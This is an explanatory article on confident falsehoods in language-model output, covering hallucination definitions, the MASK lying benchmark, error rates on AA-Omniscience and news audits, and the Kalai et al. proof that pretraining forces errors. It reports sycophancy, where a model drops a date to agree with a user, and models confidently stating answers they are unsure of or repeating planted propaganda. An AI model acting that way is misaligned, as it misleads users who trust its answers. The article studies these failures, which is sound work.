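# Confident falsehoods in language-model output and how users rely on them

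## What a confident falsehood is

Large language models are computer programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Some of what they write is false, and the false parts often read just like the true ones. In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

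The dates did not match the facts. The model was also unsure, in the only sense that clearly applies to a computer program, because it gave a different date when asked again. Yet each reply was a date with no hedge. This was partly because the prompt left no room for one, but the prompt did allow "I don't know", and the model never gave that answer.

A confident falsehood is a false statement given without any sign of doubt, however uncertain the model is internally. Internal uncertainty doesn't always lead to an error, since a model that is unsure between two dates may happen to print the right one. If it states the wrong one without a hedge, that is a confident falsehood. So is a wrong date that the model returns a hundred times with no internal uncertainty, perhaps because many web pages carry the same mistake. "Possibly 15 June, but I'm not certain" does not count, even if the date is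 wrong, because it expresses doubt.

The wider problem is usually called hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. Researchers disagree about whether hedged errors count as hallucinations. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for excluding them. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, because current models write fluently about everything, so fluency can't distinguish confident answers from uncertain ones, and because an unhedged wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. They reviewed papers on hallucination from five major conferences and found that most did not separate confident errors from hedged ones. *Do Large Language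 Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of models, most of which record whether an answer was right but not whether it came with a warning.

An abstention is a response that declines to give an answer, such as "I don't know". Calibration is the match between confidence, stated or measured, and how often answers are right. If a model attaches 70 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers and about seventy are correct, it is well calibrated. The other thirty or so are still wrong, and the user receives them as confident falsehoods if the text leaves out the 70 per cent figure.

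### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step until the answer is complete. The picking is called sampling. For a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of getting exactly that answer is the product of the steps:

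$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". The next word could plausibly be "right", "around" or "back", so a model may give different answers to the same question.

Sampling does no harm in a story, but when a user asks for a fact, the printed answer doesn't show how the model's probability was spread over the possible answers. A model might put nearly all of its probability on 14 July when asked for France's national day, but scatter it over dozens of dates when asked for Kalai's birthday. Sampling returns one date in each case. The user sees "14-07" and "15-06", with nothing on the screen to show that the second date had a much lower probability.

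Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same question can get different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to the way servers process many users' requests together. The size of the group changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and can make a different token the most probable. A user therefore cannot conclude much from a single answer, or treat a changed answer as evidence that the model has rechecked the question.

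The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens To Agents* that this text is collected only up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff; OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a cutoff of September 2024. Nobody labels the sentences true or false at this stage. OpenAI explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern, but a birthday follows no pattern. This is the core of the statistical explanation Kalai and colleagues give for their three dates.

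Pretraining produces a base model, which, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses, continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, a base model might well add more questions, since the web is full of quizzes and exam papers. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate good responses to instructions. They also train it on people's preferences between pairs of its answers and, for some tasks, on the results of automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. People may prefer an answer because it is accurate or because of how it sounds, whereas the automatic checks depend only on the result.

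In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hypothesize that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They survey a good deal of evidence for this. The hypothesis would fit the way chatbots tend to sound much the same whether the training text covers a subject thoroughly or barely covers it.

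Without web search, a model can draw only on its training and the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which developers combine models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. When the system searches, it gives the model the pages it finds, and the model's answer continues from both the question and the pages. This helps a lot with recent events and obscure facts, but it adds new sources of error, since the search may find a bad page or the model may misreport a good one. Some questions also have no answer that a search could find. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and none had the title or year right.

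### Errors against a text and errors about the world

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize an article reporting that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish two errors. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the article, as when the summary says the FDA rejected the vaccine. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the article neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine.

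The added claim about China might well be true, so researchers also distinguish faithfulness, which is consistency with the supplied text, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) explains that an output can be unfaithful to its source and still factually correct. An output can also be faithful but false, as when a summary repeats a mistake in the original article.

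Confident falsehoods differ in what a reader needs to check them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it returned 2 or 3. A reader can catch that error by looking at the question, but needs another source to catch a wrong birthday.

These terms have shifted over the years. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme, from a set of tests called HalluLens, that redefines extrinsic hallucinations as responses unsupported by the text expected to be in the model's pretraining data. Under that definition, a model that repeats a popular web myth is not hallucinating, because text on the web supports the myth. The answer is still a confident falsehood that misleads the reader.

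Errors can also be sorted by what happens when the model is asked again. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question in several equivalent wordings, and also vary the instructions and sampling settings. If at least one version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had the information but failed to use it. If every version produces a wrong answer without expressing doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If no version produces the right answer but at least one expresses doubt, they classify the question as expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination. The labels depend on how many versions the researchers try, because another version could change a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse.

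This is a sensible way to diagnose a model, but it labels questions rather than the individual answers users receive. A user who is wrongly told "15 June", with no hedge, has received a confident falsehood even if the model would have answered "I don't know" to a different wording of the question.

"Confabulation" has other meanings as well. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* follows earlier work in using it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change unpredictably when the input stays the same. Kalai's three birthdays fit this definition. A mistake that is identical every time does not, though Kim and colleagues could well call it a confabulation too.

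### Lies, and the quarrel over the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions. A person must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. A hallucination does not meet the second condition, since nothing suggests that DeepSeek-V3 had Kalai's correct birthday and output a different date.

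Applying the definition to a model requires a way to establish what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and, if the answers agree, treat the shared answer as its belief. They then set a task that gives the model a reason to state something else, such as writing a press statement that would read better with a false claim in it. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and treat a false belief only as an inaccuracy. If the neutral answers disagree, they record no belief and therefore no lie, which would probably be the result for Kalai's birthday. The method is weaker on the intention to deceive, because Ren and colleagues build it into the scenarios and do not check for it separately.

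*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes a wrong answer to a plain question from a wrong answer given by a model that has the right one available but has open or implied instructions to mislead. Either kind is a confident falsehood if the model states it without a hedge, and users usually can't tell which kind they have received.

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models perceive nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive, and de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that the word could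 stigmatize people who do hallucinate, and suggest "AI misinformation".

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further and reject all comparisons to humans, including the idea that these systems make mistakes or make up facts. Their objection would also apply to the term "confabulation".

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true, describes these programs better than "lying" or "hallucinating". If they are right, the label fits a correct birthday as well as a wrong one, because the same process produced both without regard for truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether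 the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On Fisher's account, whether a particular model bullshits depends on how it works, which experiments can investigate. "Hallucination" remains in general use, mostly because people recognise it.

### The path of one false claim

Suppose a volunteer is making a web page of computer scientists' birthdays and asks a chatbot for Kalai's. The model doesn't strongly favor any one date, so sampling selects one, and the chatbot replies "1 January".

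The volunteer, with dozens of names still to go, may simply copy it down. That would be over-reliance, which means accepting a model's wrong answer when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of research in medicine, notes that users may accept fluent, credible-looking answers uncritically, particularly when they lack the expertise or time to verify them.

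The volunteer may instead vaguely remember a summer birthday and object. The model may then drop 1 January and agree on June. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy, and here it would replace one wrong date with another that the volunteer now believes is confirmed. Even without arguing, the volunteer can ask the same question again in a new conversation, get "15 June" as a newly sampled answer, and stop there because it matches the memory.

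The page is published with the date 15 June in a table, next to other dates that are correct. Readers cannot see the discarded answer or the objection that led to the new one. The page may carry a notice at the bottom that AI helped produce the text, but the notice does not identify the wrong date. Some months later, another person asks a chatbot with web search for Kalai's birthday. The chatbot finds the page and answers "15 June" with a link to it, which is wrong even though it matches the source.

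## How often models state falsehoods

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured a hallucination rate of 81 per cent for GPT-5, while OpenAI found that 4.5 per cent of the model's claims were wrong. The results are compatible because they measure different things. *AA-Omniscience* used difficult questions, gave the model no way to look anything up, and calculated the rate only over the questions it failed to answer correctly. OpenAI used ordinary ChatGPT conversations with web search on and calculated the rate over every claim the model made.

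Other published figures differ for similar reasons. None of them means much until one knows what the testers asked and what they divided by.

### Hard questions without web search

AA-Omniscience, the test behind the 81 per cent, launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The test is closed-book, so the model sees only the question, with no web search or documents. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

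Jackson and colleagues used a program to write the questions from authoritative sources, and meant them to require facts that only an expert in the field would know. They then tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. A model that fails a third of these questions would presumably fail far fewer of the questions people usually ask a chatbot.

A second model grades the answers. For one question, the tested model must give the heating value of a type of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. Wrong answers that come with a warning have no separate grade, so "Possibly 28.0, but check" would probably count as incorrect, although it is not a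 confident falsehood.

If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ the partially correct ones, $i$ the incorrect ones and $a$ the questions not attempted, the three main measures are:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or if it never answers. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

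In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting comes first, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. The rest follows by subtraction. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 79 correctly and about 79 − 67 = 12 incorrectly, which leaves 9 that it answers partially or declines. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57 per cent. (The published scores are rounded, so the exact figure could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 per cent.)

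The 57 per cent hallucination rate covers only the 21 questions that Fable, the top model in the ranking, didn't get right. For someone who has just received an answer from Fable, the more useful figure is how often its answers are wrong, which is 12 out of roughly 91 attempts, or about 13 per cent. The hallucination rate instead describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer, and in those cases Fable is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline or give a partly correct one.

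The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how many wrong answers a model gives in total. A model with the same 57 per cent rate but only 20 per cent accuracy would get about 46 of every 100 questions wrong, nearly four times as many as Fable.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking, both about 4 per cent. When they don't have the right answer, they almost always decline or give a partial one. This caution comes with lower accuracy than Fable's. Versions of Fable have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can have a net score above 64. At a 4 per cent hallucination rate, that means each gives at most about 66 correct answers and 4 wrong ones out of 100 questions, compared with Fable's 79 and 12.

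Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good, and by that measure Fable is better. If a Gemini model's accuracy were 50 per cent, it would give 2 wrong answers in 100. It would then be better than Fable only for a user who considered a wrong answer about three times as bad as a right one is good. That weighting seems reasonable for someone checking drug doses, but less so for someone doing a crossword.

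A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0 per cent. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8 per cent, though judging by its name it is a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

### Scores over time

In version 1.1, which appeared in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models score lower as a result, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

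Models have improved considerably since the original results, in which only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36 per cent, so it gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were slightly more accurate, at 39 per cent each, but their hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent mean they gave about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16 per cent right but gave just 22 wrong answers per 100, because it often declined to answer.

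The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year. The later set of questions was harder, so if anything the scores understate the improvement.

Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored, on average, 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers were widely training their models on the public questions, the models would do better on those.

### Knowing more and guessing more

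A new model can give both more correct answers and more wrong answers than the one it replaces if it declines to answer less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model and the developer's tests of it, reports an example. Anthropic sorted responses to the public AA-Omniscience questions into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Opus 5's accuracy was 11 per cent higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its rate of wrong answers was 6 per cent higher.

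If these are percentage points of all questions, as the breakdown suggests, abstentions must have fallen by 17 points. In effect, Opus 5 attempted 17 more questions in every 100 and got about 11 of them right. This raised the net score by 5 points to 49 (Anthropic writes it as 0.49, for the older version of the test). If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, the same change would have lowered the score by a point.

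In its summary, Anthropic acknowledges that false claims became slightly more common with Opus 5 even as accuracy rose, and reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. It also notes that Opus 5's abstention rate is closer to that of Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, than to those of earlier Opus models.

More capable models do not always guess more. Claude 4.1 Opus combined high accuracy with a relatively low hallucination rate in the original AA-Omniscience results, and the Gemini 4 models show that a recent, capable model can decline nearly every question it would get wrong. When Jackson and colleagues compared their results with a broad index of model ability, Minimax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but guessed a lot, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than its general ability would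 suggest. How often a model guesses seems to depend a lot on what developers reward in training.

Closed-book results may also be a poor predictor of what a model does when it can look things up. In another of Anthropic's tests, a teammate gives the model a faulty command for a software tool absent from the model's training and asks it to do something similar. The model can guess at the right command or read the documentation first. Opus 5, which had guessed more than its predecessor at expert trivia, came close to the maximum score for reading first, ahead of every earlier Claude model.

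### Ordinary conversations

Most people use chatbots for easier questions than these, often with web search. For GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI measured errors in production traffic, meaning conversations from the actual use of ChatGPT, with browsing enabled:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
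| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The "thinking" version works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI describes it as the successor to o3, and the main version as the successor to GPT-4o. The thinking version's responses contained a major error less than a quarter as often as o3's, and it made almost as many correct claims.

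These rates are far below the 49 wrong answers per 100 that GPT-5 gave on AA-Omniscience. Web search may explain part of the difference, but the questions were also much easier, and the two sets of figures can't show how much each contributed.

The first two columns of the table count different things. A claim-level rate treats each factual statement separately, so an answer with nine correct dates and one wrong one has an error rate of 10 per cent. A response-level rate treats the whole answer as a failure if it contains an error that counts. Long answers therefore do worse at the response level even when their individual claims are just as reliable. If each claim has a probability $e$ of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is:

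$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If a model gets 1 per cent of its claims wrong, an answer with seven claims has about a 7 per cent chance of containing an error. For an answer with fifty claims, such as a long research summary, the chance is nearly 40 per cent.

GPT-5's figures don't follow this formula. A response with 7.2 correct claims and a 4.5 per cent error rate has about 7.5 claims in total, so 29 per cent of responses should contain at least one error. OpenAI's figure of 4.8 per cent is much lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors are concentrated in a few responses. Many of the other responses may contain a minor error.

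OpenAI published newer figures with GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, a website that covers AI, 0.8 per cent of that model's claims were wrong, and 5.8 per cent of its responses had at least one major error. These figures can't be fairly compared with the 2025 ones. The same report gives GPT-5 figures of 1.1 per cent of claims and 7.3 per cent of responses, where the 2025 chart had 4.5 and 4.8, so the prompts, the grading or the definition of an error must have changed. Within the newer set, GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, at 1.5 and 8.8 per cent, and GPT-5.2 was better than both.

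OpenAI used another AI model, with web access, to grade these responses. This is the only practical way to check thousands of answers, but the grader's mistakes matter more as error rates fall. If it wrongly marks one correct claim in 200 as false, that adds half a percentage point, most of a measured rate of 0.8 per cent. The grader can also miss errors, especially if it relies on the same bad web page as the model it is grading. Jackson and colleagues had an easier task because each question had a reference answer, and they chose the grading model that agreed best with human graders.

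### Figures that give only an improvement

Developers often report how much a model has improved without giving the rate itself. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance (The Verge, 2026). That is a large improvement, but a patient would also want to know the rate, because a fall from 20 per cent to about 10 would produce the same figure as a fall from 2 per cent to about 1.

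According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, the system card for the larger GPT-5.5 reports that its individual claims were right about 23 per cent more often than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3 per cent less likely to contain a mistake. The explanation offered is that GPT-5.5 puts more facts into each answer, which would produce such a gap under the formula above. But a 23 per cent increase is possible only if at most 81 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims were right. Either the test conversations were much harder than ordinary ones, or karozieminski has misdescribed a fall in errors as a rise in accuracy.

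OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both test models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in real use. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and that Astra made substantially fewer than Sol.

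OpenAI also checks whether the new model repeats the specific error a user flagged, and both Sol and Astra repeated it much less often than the previous model. This is limited evidence of better accuracy, because a model can replace the flagged error with a different one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai in three attempts. If a user had flagged "3 July", either of the other two answers would have counted as not repeating the error.

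The GPT-5.6 card also reports a measurement that comes closer to confident falsehoods than any of those above. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final response, and used an automatic labeller to look for problems, including "concealed uncertainty". The labeller found concealed uncertainty about 10 per cent less often in Sol's responses than in GPT-5.5's. The conversations were a roughly representative sample, which is an advantage over using flagged ones. But OpenAI tested many kinds of behavior with a lenient threshold for significance and didn't correct for the number of tests, so the difference could well be partly noise.

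### What outside auditors have found

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out the largest independent check of AI assistants' answers about the news. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of them. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* notes that 81 per cent of the 2,709 core responses had an issue of some kind, significant or not.

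The 45 per cent includes responses that the journalists marked down for poor sourcing, missing context or mixing opinion with fact, so it is not a rate of falsehoods, although people often quote it as one. The closest figure to a falsehood rate is the 20 per cent of responses with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated information. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its responses, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with about a third for the other three assistants.

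Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31 per cent of responses. These faults would include invented references, like the dissertation titles that three chatbots produced for Kalai, as well as real articles cited for something they don't contain and answers that lacked a necessary source. The share of responses with invented references must therefore be lower than 31 per cent, possibly much lower. Readers can usually detect an invented reference with a search, but they have to open and read a real article to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

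The assistants were already improving when the study came out. The BBC had run a smaller study earlier in 2025, and the full report by the EBU and BBC shows that, in the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, although the models tested in all four assistants were by then at least nine months older than the current ones.

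NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs a harsher test, which checks whether chatbots repeat false claims already spreading online. In August 2025, the chatbots did so 35 per cent of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate had doubled in a year and linked the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web.

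The measured rate also depends on whether the denominator includes questions the chatbots declined to answer. In August 2024, they declined 31 per cent of NewsGuard's questions, and a year later they declined none. If they repeated falsehoods in about 18 per cent of all cases in 2024, they did so in about a quarter of the cases they answered. The rate among answered questions therefore rose from about 25 to 35 per cent, well short of doubling. A little under half of the overall increase came from answering more often. The rest may come from web search, since NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi points out that chatbots now draw on pages that propagandists have planted for them to find.

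NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false responses at just over 28 per cent in January 2026, based on tests of 11 chatbots with 10 false claims. With so few claims, a different ten could shift the result by several points.

A more recent test had a more encouraging result. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and put them to popular chatbots and search engines. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot could mostly debunk false stories and still repeat them 28 per cent of the time, so this may not be much of an improvement on January.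 The test does suggest that people may get a less reliable AI answer from a search engine than from a chatbot.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported similar failures. Several models gave it misinformation when it asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published an article on the claim, so a correct answer was available on the web. These examples show that the problem persists in current chatbots, but not how common it is, because Full Fact picked questions that models were likely to get wrong.

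BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 study in BMJ Open that found problems with half of chatbots' answers to health questions. The researchers asked five chatbots ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice (BMJ Future Health, 2026). They collected the answers in February 2025, before GPT-5 existed. The finding is a good reason to worry about leading questions on health, but it isn't an estimate of how often today's chatbots mislead patients.

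Full Fact has since started a benchmark that is closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the responses to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. However, chatbots presented old figures and policies as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A test with a single reference answer could easily mark such an answer as right because it is correct for a reader in England, even though it is false for one in Scotland.

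## Why training produces confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain confident falsehoods in two steps, one for each stage of training. Pretraining produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could replace those errors with "I don't know", but developers judge their models mostly by tests that give no credit for that answer. Kalai and colleagues prove the claim about pretraining mathematically, while their claim about post-training is an argument about incentives that experiments so far support only in part.

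### From generating statements to classifying them

The proof starts from the fact that any program that generates statements can also classify them as valid or not. For example, "Kalai's birthday is 15 June" counts as valid if the model gives that sentence a probability above some cut-off. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would make a good classifier. But no classifier can do well on birthdays that appear nowhere in the training text, so a model that gives such birthdays must generate falsehoods.

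Kalai and colleagues formalize this with a finite set $\mathcal{X}$ of plausible statements, split into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ over these statements. They assume it contains no errors, to rule out bad data as the cause of the model's errors. Real training text does contain errors, which should only raise the model's error rate. The pretrained model has its own distribution, $\hat p$. Its generation error rate, $\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$, is the chance that a statement it generates is false.

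The classifier faces a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors picked evenly at random. It accepts a statement $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Its own error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. Corollary 1 of the paper connects the two rates:

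$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for something like a birthday. The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, is the gap between how often the model generates statements in $\mathcal{A}$, the set above the cut-off, and how often they occur in the training text.

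Each false statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classifier's error rate.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of statements at or below the cut-off. The valid ones make up $p(\mathcal{B})/2$ of the test, and doubling that gives $p(\mathcal{B})$. The probability the model puts on $\mathcal{B}$ is within $\delta$ of $p(\mathcal{B})$. Valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest, at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| - \delta$, is on falsehoods. Adding the accepted falsehoods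 to this gives the corollary.

The bound can be very tight, as in the case of a birthday that is missing from the training text. Suppose the model must give a date and spreads its probability evenly over all 365. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

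Spelling, at the other extreme, follows rules that a model can learn, so the classifier makes hardly any mistakes and the lower bound on the model's errors is very low. Consistent with this, pretrained models spell well but invent people's birthdays.

### Why a model that always abstains escapes

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and the theorem allows for this through $\delta$. Suppose the training text has answers to birthday questions 90 per cent of the time and "I don't know" the other 10 per cent, which counts as valid. The model that always abstains puts all its probability on a response that makes up 10 per cent of the training text, so $\delta$ is 0.9. Its classifier rejects all the correct dates, which are 45 per cent of the test. Doubling 0.45 and subtracting 0.9 gives zero, so the bound permits an error rate of zero.

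A model with a large $\delta$ can still be inaccurate. For example, one that gave 15 June as everybody's birthday would have a large $\delta$ but would nearly always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a measure of calibration, but a narrower one than the match between confidence and accuracy. It compares only how often the model generates its more probable statements with how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because it rewards a model for giving that text high probability. If a model put 70 per cent of its probability on statements that made up only 60 per cent of the text, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions. Training should already have made that adjustment by the time it finishes.

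The theorem therefore applies to base models, which imitate their training text, and not to every possible language model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is poor at imitating human writing, the skill that pretraining rewards.

### Facts that appear only once

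For facts without a pattern, the number of errors this forces in practice depends on how much the training text leaves out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala found a way to estimate this for a simplified model without questions or abstentions. The 2025 paper extends their result to include both.

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one statement from a collection of $N$ birthday statements, sampled from everything people write about birthdays, that person's birthday will be missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once. So the share of statements that occur once, the singleton rate, estimates how often the next statement would give a birthday that the collection doesn't contain.

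If 20 per cent of the statements are singletons, about 20 per cent of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A calibrated model generates dates for such people as often as human writers do, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20 per cent. With the correction terms, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

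$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \left(\frac{2}{m} + \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

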